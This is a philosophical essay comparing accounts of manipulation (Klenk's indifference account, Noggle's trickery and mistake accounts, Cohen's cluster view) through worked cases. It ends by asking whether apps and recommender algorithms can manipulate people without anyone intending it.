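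We could therefore ask whether the influencer would have used the same means if she had believed they would work equally well without helping the target see any reasons. This test is close to the thought Klenk attributed to manipulators in 2020, and it avoids both problems with the draft's conditionals. It depends on what Mike believed about his figures, so it doesn't matter that they were wrong. We also have to suppose that a bad proof would work on Spock, which is far-fetched, but we can easily guess what the cynic would do if one did.

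The answers to such questions are easy to reverse, as Klenk does in the 2022 article. He asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if they had not revealed reasons for being mindful, and writes that the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no". By his own account, the answer that makes them manipulative should be "yes", since designers who only wanted people to keep using the app would have chosen the notifications anyway.

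Even a correct answer to a question of this kind is only evidence about the influencer's reasons, not a definition of manipulation. Mike might show Janice accurate figures because he wants her to see the danger, yet be the sort of father who would have used false ones if nothing better were available. That is a flaw in his character, but it doesn't change why he showed her the accurate ones.

### What it takes to reveal a reason

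In the draft, Klenk says that a means of influence reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to act, think or feel in ways that her reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons. A clear explanation can therefore reveal reasons even if the listener misses the point. A trick does not reveal reasons if it gets someone to do the right thing without her seeing why it is right.

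An influencer can reveal reasons without arguing. One of Klenk's 2020 examples of non-manipulative influence is telling someone to stop smoking because all the experts agree that smoking causes cancer, which passes on a reason without the evidence behind it. The draft adds that pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion can also reveal reasons.

Emotions can help people notice things. If someone screams at a pedestrian who is about to step in front of a bus, the scream gives her no time to think, but the fright makes her look up and see the bus. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk replies in the 2022 article that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they have not reflected on, and that an influence can reveal those reasons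 without prompting any reflection.

But an emotion can also produce sensible behaviour without revealing a reason for it. Gorin mentions someone who makes a woman sad because she tends to behave reasonably when sad. Her sadness has nothing to do with the reasons for what she then does. In other cases, he says, people need an emotion to recognise a reason at all.

Guilt can influence someone with or without helping them see a reason. Janice's parents will suffer if she goes to New York, which gives her some reason not to go, though perhaps not a very strong one. If she hadn't thought about it, telling her once might make her feel a little guilty and help her take their feelings into account. Telling her all weekend gives her no further information, which suggests that Mike is relying on the force of the guilt and not on anything it might help her see. Klenk classifies the case as manipulation,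 but strictly speaking, Barnhill's description leaves this open because she doesn't say why Mike chose guilt over the crime figures.

An influencer can also mislead people by revealing a real reason. Gorin describes a medical researcher recruiting terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them, truthfully, that the new drug has serious side effects but extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He does not tell them that this means two months instead of one. The patients learn of a genuine reason to take part, and the researcher might claim to have revealed it under the 2020 and 2022 wording, which mentions only reasons for doing what the influencer wants. The draft's explanation of revealing reasons is better here because it requires helping people to do what their reasons support, and many patients would rather have one comfortable month than two miserable ones.

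Cases where the influencer supplies the reason himself are less clear. In an example from the 2020 chapter, little Daniel won't go to bed, and his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he does. Klenk counts this as manipulation, because the promise isn't meant to show Daniel his reasons for going to bed. Klenk presumably means reasons Daniel already had, such as being tired. But by promising chocolate, his mother gives him a new reason and makes sure he knows about it.

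If new reasons count, it is hard to see why Daniel's mother is a manipulator. If they don't, a manager who gets people to work on Sunday by offering double pay seems to be one too. Threats raise the same question, since a robber wants his victim to see clearly why she should hand over her purse. He satisfies both of the draft's conditionals, because he would drop a threat that gave her no reason to comply. The draft does treat coercion as distinct from manipulation, but in the 2022 article Klenk allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that also involves force and a loss of agency.

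### Always manipulation, but not always wrong

Klenk thinks a person either manipulates or doesn't, but how wrong the manipulation is depends on the context. In the draft, he says that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that call for persuasion in that situation. Parents often just want a small child to do something and don't take care to explain why, which may be fine. As the child gets older, people expect the parents to give more reasons. Klenk thinks his account explains this, because manipulation becomes harder to justify as the other person becomes more capable of responding to reasons.

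Gorin takes a similar view. He describes Mildred, who has dementia and an infection, and whose son cannot persuade her to go to hospital. She sometimes mistakes him for her late husband. The next time she does, he plays along and says he would like her to go, and she agrees. Gorin has no doubt that the son manipulates her, but he also suggests that manipulation may be permissible when someone cannot respond to the relevant reasons. He adds that this exception is too broad as it stands, since it would also permit people to lead her into doing things she has no reason to do.

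Klenk leaves context to the evaluation question, which keeps the definition of manipulation free of moral assumptions. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that people can deceive only where others expect them to tell the truth, which led Klenk to consider making context part of the definition. Mildred's son would then not be manipulating her at all. But Klenk thinks that lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other even though they don't expect to be given reasons.

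This also lets him accept that his definition is broad. In the 2022 article, he admits that it makes very many sales manipulative, because sellers don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons, but he answers that manipulation need not be a problem. He is less consistent about whether there is always something at least slightly wrong with it. In a note in the 2020 chapter, he finds "a slight blemish" in even acceptable manipulation, because persuasion would have been better if it had worked as well. In the 2021 draft, he says that lovers may manipulate each other "without moral residue".

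Mixed motives make it hard to classify influence as simply manipulative or not. Suppose the fundraiser first throws out every letter that exaggerates the need for donations, then sends whichever of the others raises the most money. His concern for donors' reasons explains why he rejected some letters, but not why he chose this one from the rest. Klenk (2024) says that what matters is whether revealing reasons "plays a decisive role" in the choice, but here it is decisive at the first stage and plays no part at the second. If the first stage is enough to make his influence non-manipulative, he can pick the letter that makes donors most ashamed without manipulating them, as long as everything in it is accurate. If it isn't enough, he manipulates donors even when the remaining letters differ only in typeface and he picks the one that raises more money.

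## Which account sorts the cases better, intention or indifference?

The indifference account has trouble with mixed motives like the fundraiser's, but every definition of manipulation has trouble with some cases, so it is fairer to compare the account with its rivals on the same cases.

Noggle offers a rival account in *Manipulation* (2025), defining manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or excessive guilt, which the trickery account already covered. It can also be an akratic act, in which the target acts against her own better judgement out of weakness of will. Noggle uses akratic choice to explain pressure, such as nagging, which often deceives nobody.

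The table compares this mistake account with Noggle's older trickery account and the 2024 version of Klenk's indifference account. "Yes" means the influencer manipulates someone.

| Case | Trickery account | Mistake account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he cooked or he will hurt himself | No | Only if she gives in out of weakness or misjudges the threat | Yes |
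| Taylor, who hates drinking, drinks with his fraternity to keep his cheap room | No | Only if he drinks against his better judgement | Yes |
| A politician makes sexist remarks because his opponents' anger will help him | No | Only if their angry response is a mistake | Yes |
| A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils will take more of it | No | Only if choosing by position is a mistake | Yes |
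| Egon lies and flatters, and thinks that other people's ideal state is whatever serves him | No | Depends on whose standard decides what is a mistake | Yes |
| A candidate dresses up for a job interview | Only if she wants the panel to overrate her | Only if the panel overrates her | Yes, if she does it only because it works |
| A woman hugs a frightened friend to calm her | No | No | Yes |
| An advertisement shows a car on an empty mountain road | Only if the advertiser thinks the desire it creates is unwarranted | Only if it leads buyers into a mistake | Yes |
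| A father sings to distract his toddler while he puts her shoes on | No | No | Yes |
| A sincere preacher gives bad reasons for thinking that the world is about to end | No | Yes, by an objective standard | No, if she is trying to show people why |
| An adviser tells a client only those true facts that favour the fund that pays him commission | Yes, if he thinks the other facts matter | Yes, if the client goes wrong as a result | Depends on whether his selection is part of his means |

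Klenk gives the trickery and indifference verdicts on the first four cases, and Werner gives the trickery verdict on Egon. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions to the cases, and proponents of the accounts might dispute some of them.

### Pressure and weakness of will

Klenk uses the first four cases in his 2021 draft as counterexamples to the trickery account. He argues that these influencers want the target to do something and are not trying to make anyone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse. In one case, Carola has begun to understand, after years of marriage, that Mark is a horrible cook. Mark only wants her to eat and isn't trying to convince her otherwise about his cooking.

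Noggle answers that manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically, against her own better judgment. A case from Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, fits this answer well. Sarah is trying to cut down on drinking. Her friend Percy finds her less fun sober, so he buys her drinks and calls her ungrateful if she tries to refuse. She ends up drunk, though she presumably still thought she ought to stay sober. Even the trickery account may cover Percy, because on that account a person's desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do.

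Taylor's case is different because drinking may be a sensible choice for him rather than a weak-willed one. He needs somewhere cheap to live in an expensive city, and he may have decided that the room is worth some unpleasant evenings. Carola need not be weak-willed either, since she may be right to eat a bad lunch if her husband will otherwise hurt himself. The same goes for parents who buy their daughter a phone to end weeks of nagging, since they may be right that peace is worth the money.

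Noggle acknowledges in the encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites a discussion by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Cohen has also written a response to the mistake account for the Journal of Practical Ethics. In *Manipulation: A Debate*, the special issue's editors, De Marco and Davies, scheduled the exchange for September 2026 and comments by four other authors for March 2027.

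Noggle could defend his claim by arguing that pressure makes an immediate cost seem larger than it is. Refusing a drink is awkward for a minute, but if Sarah accepts it, her regret will last longer. Noggle could then deny that a target who weighs the costs correctly, as Taylor may, has been manipulated. This is plausible in Taylor's case, because Klenk says only that Taylor feels he must drink and doesn't mention anyone trying to make him. The indifference account doesn't count the pressure as manipulation either, unless an aim or a function explains it.

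Mark's case is harder to dismiss because he plainly has an aim. On the mistake account, he manipulates Carola if she gives in out of weakness, but not if she gives in wisely, although he says and wants the same thing in both cases.

### Does a threat reveal a reason or create one?

The indifference account has its own problem with Mark, because his threat gives Carola a new reason to eat and he wants her to notice it. Klenk writes in the draft that coercers "care a great deal about reasons", since a threat won't work unless it gives the victim good reason to comply.

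A robber's threat creates a reason for his victim and reveals it in the same sentence. The two acts can also happen separately. Suppose a man buys a fierce dog and then puts up a sign about it. Buying the dog creates a reason to keep off his lawn, and the sign reveals that reason to passers-by. We therefore need to decide whether revealing a reason counts when the influencer has created it himself.

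If it doesn't count, robbers manipulate their victims, and managers who offer double pay on Sundays manipulate their staff. If it does count, the robbers and managers aren't manipulators, but Mark isn't one either, and Klenk loses one of his best counterexamples to the trickery account.

A third possibility, which Klenk doesn't discuss, is to ask how Mark means the threat to work. He might want Carola to weigh his safety against an unpleasant lunch, in which case he coerces her. Or he might have learned that any mention of self-harm makes her panic and do whatever he asks. If he relies on that panic, he doesn't care whether she weighs anything, so he manipulates her even though he has also given her a reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz draws a similar line. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and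 instead perverts the way she makes decisions.

This would keep manipulation distinct from coercion, but it would also mean that Mark doesn't manipulate Carola as long as he relies on her judgement. Many people would still call what he does emotional blackmail, which the encyclopedia lists among common manipulative tactics. He would be at fault for making her options worse, and indifference to her reasons doesn't explain why.

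### An angry opposition and a school cafeteria

In Klenk's case of provoked anger, a politician who believes voters are irrational makes sexist remarks to enrage the opposition. Their protests annoy undecided voters and his own supporters, as he had hoped. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist remarks, so he isn't trying to make his opponents feel anything inappropriate.

A defender of the trickery account could look for another norm that the manipulator wants people to violate. Klenk considers this reply for a case like Gorin's, in which a politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. Perhaps her voters violate a norm against acting on insincere influence. But manipulating people would then mean getting them to violate a norm against being manipulated, which is close to circular.

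Radim Bělohrad defends Noggle's theory differently in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), arguing that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This fits the provocative politician well, since his opponents might have kept quiet if they had known he wanted them angry. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well because, as the encyclopedia points out, the influencer's aim is often obvious.

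The mistake account can probably handle the case too. The opponents are right to be angry but wrong to think that their protest will hurt him, and he is counting on that error. Suppose instead that they know what he is doing and protest anyway because they think silence would be worse. They then make no mistake, so he manipulates them on the indifference account but not on the mistake account. It isn't clear that the indifference account gives the better answer here, because although he provoked them on purpose, they understood this and decided for themselves.

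The cafeteria manager knows that pupils take more of some foods when those foods are put in certain places, and he uses this to promote healthy ones. Klenk argues that the manager wants the pupils to eat better and merely accepts that they won't be choosing for good reasons. Some defenders of such nudges reply that something has to go at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

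The example shows that the manager can't excuse himself by saying he had to put the food somewhere, but not that he manipulates the pupils. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, and even Klenk calls the case only "arguably" manipulation. A defender of the mistake account could also argue that taking the nearest salad isn't a mistake, because people don't usually need to deliberate about lunch. The cafeteria is therefore weak evidence against either of Noggle's accounts.

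### Egon and the school principal

Egon is a more serious problem for the trickery account. Werner places him at the extreme end of a range that includes ordinary people, who often persuade themselves that what suits them is also good for others. The more selfishness distorts someone's idea of what is good for other people, the less often the trickery account counts him as a manipulator. Werner thinks he should count as one more often, since selfishness and lack of concern seem typical of manipulators.

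Werner also describes a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group. The principal thinks she ought to fear his group and know her place, so by his standards he is improving her. Werner then supposes that the principal also wants to stop her thinking clearly. Even this isn't manipulation on the trickery account if the principal believes she should obey without thinking.

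Werner argues that the account can also classify behavior as manipulation when it isn't. Suppose the principal is for once helpful and informative, out of professional habit, although he still thinks the student would be better off uneducated. He moves her away from what he considers her ideal state, so the account seems to imply that he manipulates her by teaching her well. Noggle could reply that his definition requires an attempt to make someone fall short of an ideal. A principal who teaches well out of habit isn't trying to make his student worse, even if he believes that he is making her worse.

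The indifference account easily counts Egon as a manipulator, because he chooses his flattery and lies for whatever effect serves him. It also counts the principal as one when he tries to stop the student thinking, since that can't help her recognise a reason. But it may not count him when he only frightens her. In one of Werner's versions, he regards his arrogance as a sincere expression of his group's superiority, and therefore as a valid reason for her to feel awe and fear. If he uses his arrogant tone to show her this supposed reason, he isn't indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense.

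### Interview suits, jokes and hugs

The indifference account handles Egon better than the trickery account, but it seems to count many harmless influences as manipulation. The encyclopedia uses the example of a candidate who dresses up for an interview to object to defining manipulation as non-rational influence, and the objection applies to Klenk's account too. If the candidate wears a suit only because panels prefer people in suits, the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain her choice.

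Klenk could answer that a suit gives the panel some relevant information, because it shows that the candidate knows what employers expect and takes the interview seriously. A candidate who wears it to show this is not manipulating anyone. But another might wear the same suit without thinking about what it shows, just because her brother said it would help. It would be strange if only the second candidate manipulated the panel.

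A similar answer works better for jokes. People who tell jokes want to make others laugh, and usually do so by giving them something funny. If there can be reasons for amusement, as there are for fear and guilt, a good joke reveals one. A television producer who adds recorded laughter to a weak joke makes viewers laugh more without making the joke any funnier. On the indifference account, the recorded laughter is manipulation and the good joke is not, which is roughly what one would expect.

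Comforting people is harder to explain in this way. A hug may show a frightened woman that she isn't alone, which is a reason to be less afraid. But her friend may hug her only because hugs calm people down, and would have made her a hot drink if that worked better. The friend influences her on purpose and didn't choose the hug to reveal reasons, so the friend meets both of Klenk's conditions for manipulation. Neither of Noggle's accounts has this problem, because the friend neither causes a mistake nor tries to.

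Klenk can accept the result, since he thinks manipulation is often permissible. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen similarly counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes well, and he argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who call an influence manipulative usually mean it partly as a criticism. If the word covers hugs, we still have to explain what makes some manipulation wrong. Klenk answers that it violates norms that call for persuasion in that situation.

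This answer is most convincing in cases involving parents and small children. A father who sings to distract his toddler while he puts her shoes on does nothing wrong. If he starts singing whenever his wife wants to discuss their debts, he treats her badly, although he uses the same method for much the same reason. It makes sense to say that he manipulates both of them, but that only his wife can expect him to discuss the matter with her.

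Advertising is a less damaging example because philosophers already disagree about whether it is manipulative. The encyclopedia cites the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and the philosopher Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. If Klenk's account implies that most advertisements without information are manipulative, that implication was already controversial. Counting hugs as manipulation is a more serious problem for the account, because hardly anyone would have called them that before.

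### The zealot and the selective adviser

Other cases suggest the indifference account is too narrow. Dunstan describes a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world is about to end and sells emergency rations on the same programme. Suppose she sincerely believes her warning and tries to show her viewers why. Her reasons are bogus, and people may spend their savings because of them, but she isn't indifferent to whether her viewers see what she takes to be reasons.

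Klenk doesn't discuss sincere zealots in the draft, but he could ask how the preacher chose her methods. Someone who is certain of a conclusion may stop caring how other people reach it. If she adds a countdown clock and frightening music because they make more people buy rations, she isn't choosing them to reveal reasons to her viewers, so she manipulates those viewers. If she only sets out her evidence and answers questions honestly, she misleads them without manipulating them. On the trickery account, neither version of the preacher manipulates anyone, as long as she thinks the resulting fear is appropriate. The indifference account has the advantage of distinguishing the two.

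The adviser in the table raises the opposite problem, because everything he tells his client is true and relevant. He says that the fund has grown steadily and is easy to sell, but doesn't mention that a cheaper fund has done equally well. Because he reveals reasons, he might seem not to manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry about nudges that only provide information. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead people to choose food for health instead of taste.

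Klenk's best reply is that the adviser's means of influence include his selection of facts as well as the facts themselves. His commission explains that selection, and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't. He is also a manipulator on the trickery account if he knows that the missing facts matter. If he has persuaded himself that they don't, then he, like Egon, is not a manipulator on that account, but he can still be one on the indifference account if the commission explains what he left out.

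But almost everyone who argues for something selects facts. A defence lawyer presents the evidence that helps her client and leaves the rest to the prosecution. If her selection is part of her means, she manipulates the jury, and Klenk would have to say that the rules of the court permit it. It might be better to say that she doesn't manipulate the jury, because they expect a one-sided case from her and will hear the other side too, whereas the adviser's client expects him to mention anything important. However, that would make the definition depend on context, and Klenk prefers to leave context to the moral evaluation of manipulation.

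### Whose reasons count?

Several of these verdicts depend on whether a reason is something that really supports a choice, something the target regards as a reason, or something the influencer regards as one. The same question arises about ideals and mistakes in Noggle's accounts, and Werner finds problems with each answer.

By an objective standard, the sincere preacher leads her viewers into a mistake whatever she believes. But suppose two people have thought carefully and agree on what one of them should feel. It seems odd to say that the other manipulates her by helping her feel it, just because both are wrong. If the standard is the target's own, the influencer may not know what it is. That standard also fails to protect people whose standards make them easy to exploit, such as a man who thinks he should always feel guilty. The problem with using the influencer's standard is that Egon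 would not count as a manipulator.

In a 2018 paper that Werner discusses, Noggle suggests using the influencer's standard to decide whether an individual acted manipulatively, and an objective standard to guide public policy, for example on whether doctors should use nudges. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulation". Werner also says that Noggle's mistake account seems to leave open whose perspective determines what is a mistake.

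Klenk's answer is partly objective, because he takes revealing reasons to mean helping people do what their reasons really support. But on his account, whether someone is a manipulator depends on whether the *aim* of revealing reasons explains their choice of means, and people can only aim to reveal what they take to be reasons. That is why Mike's outdated crime figures did not make him a manipulator. Klenk's test for who is a manipulator therefore relies on the influencer's view of the reasons, much as the trickery account relies on the influencer's view of the ideals.

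One of Klenk's own examples shows why it matters whose standard decides what counts as a reason. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, and Klenk supposes that there is good evidence for doing so, but Bart's beliefs about whom to trust prevent him from taking in any of it. Bart loves donkeys and firmly believes that people associated with them belong in office, so Kelly appeals to Biden's connection with the donkey, a symbol of his party. Klenk isn't sure whether this is manipulation, and he uses the case to question whether trickery is always enough for manipulation. The case is just as much a problem for his own account. If Bart's standard counts, the donkey is a reason, and Kelly has revealed it. If Kelly's view counts, he chose an appeal that he knew to be silly, which makes him a clear manipulator on Klenk's account.

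A rule that influencers may appeal only to reasons that move them too would be too strict. A cook who eats meat can recommend a lentil curry to a vegetarian because it contains no meat. He can see that this is a reason for her to order it, though it isn't one for him. The political theorist Keith Dowding comes close to such a rule in his conditions for ideal democratic persuasion, which, according to the encyclopedia, rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept.

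The indifference account is therefore most defensible if its test is whether the influencer is trying to reveal what he sincerely takes to be reasons for the target, given her own values and circumstances. Klenk doesn't put it this way, but this test gives sensible results for the cook and for Kelly, who doesn't think Bart's liking for donkeys is a reason to vote for Biden.

It doesn't fully solve the problem of the principal, who thinks his supposed superiority is a reason for the student to be afraid. Werner suggests a way to deal with this case. A book presented as a biography of David Hume that matches the life of Aretha Franklin isn't really a biography of Hume. Likewise, the principal's beliefs about what is good for the student may really be about his own power. But we can say this only if we judge how plausible his beliefs are, and Noggle hoped to avoid that judgment by using the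 influencer's standard.

Werner argues that people who want to avoid manipulating others face a similar difficulty. On the trickery account, they must follow their own ideals but also consider what is ideal for the other person, who may have very different values. The indifference account makes this a little easier, because they can ask whether they chose their means to help the other person see something. They still have to decide whether what they are showing her is a reason for her or only for themselves.

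### Combining definitions, or doing without one

Each account handles some cases better than others, so one might try to combine them. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence that uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. Dunstan keeps the trickery account but adds an element of indifference by extending it to what Frankfurt called bullshit.

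In a post for Cardiff University, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk objects that a list of alternatives doesn't explain what the items have in common. If they have nothing in common, there is no reason to expect all forms of manipulation to deserve the same moral response. In practice, he adds, a designer who tries to avoid one item on the list, such as hidden influence, may make another worse, such as harm. But this may just be because designers have several things to worry about, and a single definition wouldn't remove those conflicts.

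Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, a chapter of his book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, gives up the search for a definition. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria none of which is necessary. The encyclopedia lists the features that he considers relevant:

- The influencer intends to operate the target as if she were a mechanism.
- The influence works by getting into the target's head.
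- It exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that she doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

Many of these features come in degrees, so Cohen thinks there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. Iago has all the features to a high degree. Percy has fewer, since Sarah can see what he is doing, but he exploits her wish to be a good friend to get her to do something she had resolved not to do. A candidate in a suit has hardly any, because everyone at a job interview expects people to dress up. This explains why people are sure about Iago but argue about suits, which is hard to explain if manipulation is all-or-nothing.

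The disadvantage is that Cohen's view gives less guidance in disputed cases like that of the selective adviser, where people most want an answer. We learn from it which features to look for, but not how many are enough. Cohen thinks the metaphor of treating a person as a mechanism connects these features, and that seeing an influence as manipulation always involves this metaphor. Klenk uses almost the same image when he writes that manipulators treat people as automatons that sometimes happen to "run on" reasons, and Noggle also compared the manipulator's victim to a machine. The three disagree about whether a definition can replace this image.

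The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. For many purposes in applied ethics, Barnhill suggests finding the specific feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In Percy's case, we can ask whether it is wrong to use someone's fear of seeming ungrateful to break her resolution. The answer is fairly clear, and it doesn't depend on whether Sarah was akratic or Percy was indifferent.

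This works less well when a rule uses the word "manipulation", because someone then has to decide what the rule covers. Sunstein, who also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms governments should regulate. Such a definition could leave out hugs and interview suits without implying that they differ in kind from everything it includes.

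Cohen's list of features includes the intention to treat someone as a mechanism, but none of the features is necessary for manipulation. An influence that nobody intended could therefore still be manipulation if it had enough of the others.

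## Can an influence have a purpose if nobody intended it?

Suppose an exercise app sends reminders to people who have stopped using it. A program assembles the reminders from stock phrases, tries each one on a few thousand users, and keeps whichever brings the most people back. After a month, almost everybody gets a message saying their coach is disappointed in them. If a person had picked that message because guilt works, it would look much like what Mike did to Janice. But nobody picked it, and perhaps nobody at the company has read it.

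The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out five things one could say about programs like this:

- Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the program can manipulate people.
- Manipulation requires intention, so the program does not manipulate anyone.
- Manipulation in the full sense requires intention, but technologies can manipulate people in a looser sense, or influence them in a "manipulation-like" way.
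- Manipulation is a lack of concern with how one's influence works, and the program really does manipulate people to the extent that it operates without such concern.
- The program is manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both of the simplest answers. If manipulation doesn't require intention, and no other condition replaces it, then a very tall person who intimidates others by their height may count as a manipulator. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives this effect as an example of unintentional influence, but nobody would accuse someone of manipulation just for being tall. If manipulation does require intention, then a company can guilt-trip its customers without manipulating them, as long as a program chooses the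 messages.

Blaming the designer's lack of care also has an awkward consequence. Two companies might run identical programs that send the same guilt-tripping message because it brings users back. If one designer checked carefully for guilt trips but missed this one, and the other never checked, only the careless designer's program would be manipulative.

### From intentions to functions

Klenk defends the view that manipulation involves a lack of concern, but he did not always accept that unintended influence could be manipulation. In a note to his article on hidden influence, he wrote that it "does not seem right" to count unintentional hidden influence as manipulation. By 2024, an influence could meet his purpose condition by having a function instead of an aim.

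When someone shouts "Hold the door!", her aim of getting the door held explains the shout. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk argues that something similar is true of YouTube's recommender system. What the system optimises for explains what it shows people, even though it wants them to stay on the site only metaphorically. He thinks a single account can therefore cover individuals, groups and automated systems.

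Klenk points out that the connection between a company's intentions and its influence on any particular user is tenuous and hard to trace. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said in 2017 that the people who built it knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Parker's intention might explain why Facebook sends notifications at all, but it doesn't explain why a particular woman gets this notification at nine in the evening. The results of earlier notifications might explain that.

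Klenk also considers influence that emerges from many people's choices. Someone who posts a cruder and more controversial picture because such pictures get more attention may have no bad intentions. A designer may build a website on principles for "hooking" users that she learned and never questioned. Klenk thinks both people are better described as indifferent to revealing reasons than as wishing to mislead anyone.

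However, he does not explain in these posts what gives a thing its function. At least two explanations are possible, and they can lead to different answers about the same system.

### Plans and track records

Some things have a function because somebody designed them for it. A smoke alarm's function is to warn people about fires, and it has that function on the day it leaves the factory. An alarm with a flat battery still has the function, which is why we say it isn't working.

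A thing can also have a function because of what it has done in the past. Imagine a chain letter that people copy by hand, changing a few words each time. If readers more often pass on the copies that threaten bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, most copies will eventually contain the threat. The threat is there because it gets people to copy the letter, even if nobody ever added it or kept it for that reason. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

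A function of this kind takes time to acquire. When the exercise app first sends the message about the disappointed coach, the message's effects can't explain why users get it, because it hasn't had any yet. A toddler who falls over and cries may get a biscuit without having cried for one. If she then cries more often because crying has brought her biscuits, her crying has a purpose it lacked the first time. The message likewise acquires its own purpose when the program keeps it because of its effects. Before that, it shares only the general purpose of the program, which the company set up to bring users back.

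The effect also has to explain the thing's presence in the right way. Suppose a fault in an online complaints form makes customers give up halfway. No complaints get through, so nobody finds out about the fault. It persists because of its effect on customers, but it would be strange to say that it is *for* silencing them. Christopher Boorse raised a similar counterexample against Wright in 1976, in which gas from a leaking hose knocks out the scientist who would have repaired the leak. A natural reply is that a thing has a function only if some process favoured it over alternatives because of its effect. The app's program favours its reminders in this way, but no process favoured the fault in the complaints form.

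### What is a video recommender for?

In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe an imaginary engineer at Instagram. She wants an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures their interest in videos by how long they watch before scrolling on, and in advertisements by how often they click. After some training, it shows far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with gun advertisements, to Americans of every political outlook. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

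The engineer designed the algorithm to show people things that already interest them. Judged by that plan, it malfunctions when it shows insurrection videos to people who hate them. But if its function depends on the effects for which training selected its behaviour, then its function is to hold people's attention, and it is working properly when it shows them those videos.

Either function satisfies the purpose condition, because either way the algorithm's influence on people is no accident. The choice between them matters more for Klenk's other condition, that the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the means of influence. Suppose the engineer chose viewing time as her measure because she wanted people to find videos they had good reason to watch. Her concern for their reasons then helps to explain why the algorithm exists and what it measures, but not why it shows a frightened viewer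 a fifth video about civil war.

As with the fundraiser's letters, a concern for reasons affects an early decision but not a later one. For the recommender, there is a good argument for looking at the later decision, because the system influences people through the particular videos they see. Klenk seems to take this view. He writes that the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the output of YouTube's "watch next" feature, since the system doesn't, in his metaphor, "stop to ask" whether an extremist video reveals a reason to watch it.

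A device with a function but no intentions is not necessarily indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it is loud because its designers wanted it to alert people to a reason to leave the building. A recommender could likewise ask viewers a day later whether a video helped them with something they cared about, and keep showing the kinds of video that did. Their answers would be an imperfect measure of their reasons, but those reasons would help explain what the recommender shows.

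### Bypassing judgement because it works

Pepp and her colleagues offer a rival account that also doesn't require intention. They suggest looking at the influence itself: an algorithm may manipulate people if it changes their beliefs, emotions or desires in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making. The engineer in the Instagram case wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, which suggests that people who say algorithms manipulate us can't always mean that companies do.

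This suggestion is too broad. Pepp and her colleagues describe a man who has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner with whom he used to drink heavily. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires in a way that bypasses his judgement, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her colleagues therefore add that an influence counts as manipulation only if its tendency to bypass people's judgement partly explains why it is there. The algorithm shows the far-right videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But the stranger's effect on the man doesn't explain why the stranger is there or looks like his ex-partner.

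This condition resembles Wright's account of functions. In the case of the Instagram algorithm, the bypassing of judgement does explain something, even though training selected for viewing time whether people watched out of interest or horror, because horror keeps many of the viewers watching. It would be different if the videos bypassed people's judgement in a way that didn't affect how long they watched.

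The two accounts disagree about harmless recommendations. Suppose a woman who is learning to cook gets a video about sharpening knives, because people like her have tended to watch it to the end. She watches it because it is exactly what she needs. On Pepp and her colleagues' account, this isn't manipulation, since nothing has bypassed her judgement. Klenk's account seems to imply that it is, because the system would have shown her a video of a man shouting at a chef if that had held her attention longer. Pepp and her colleagues' account is closer to what most people would say about the video, but Klenk's explains why she might be uneasy about the system that picked it.

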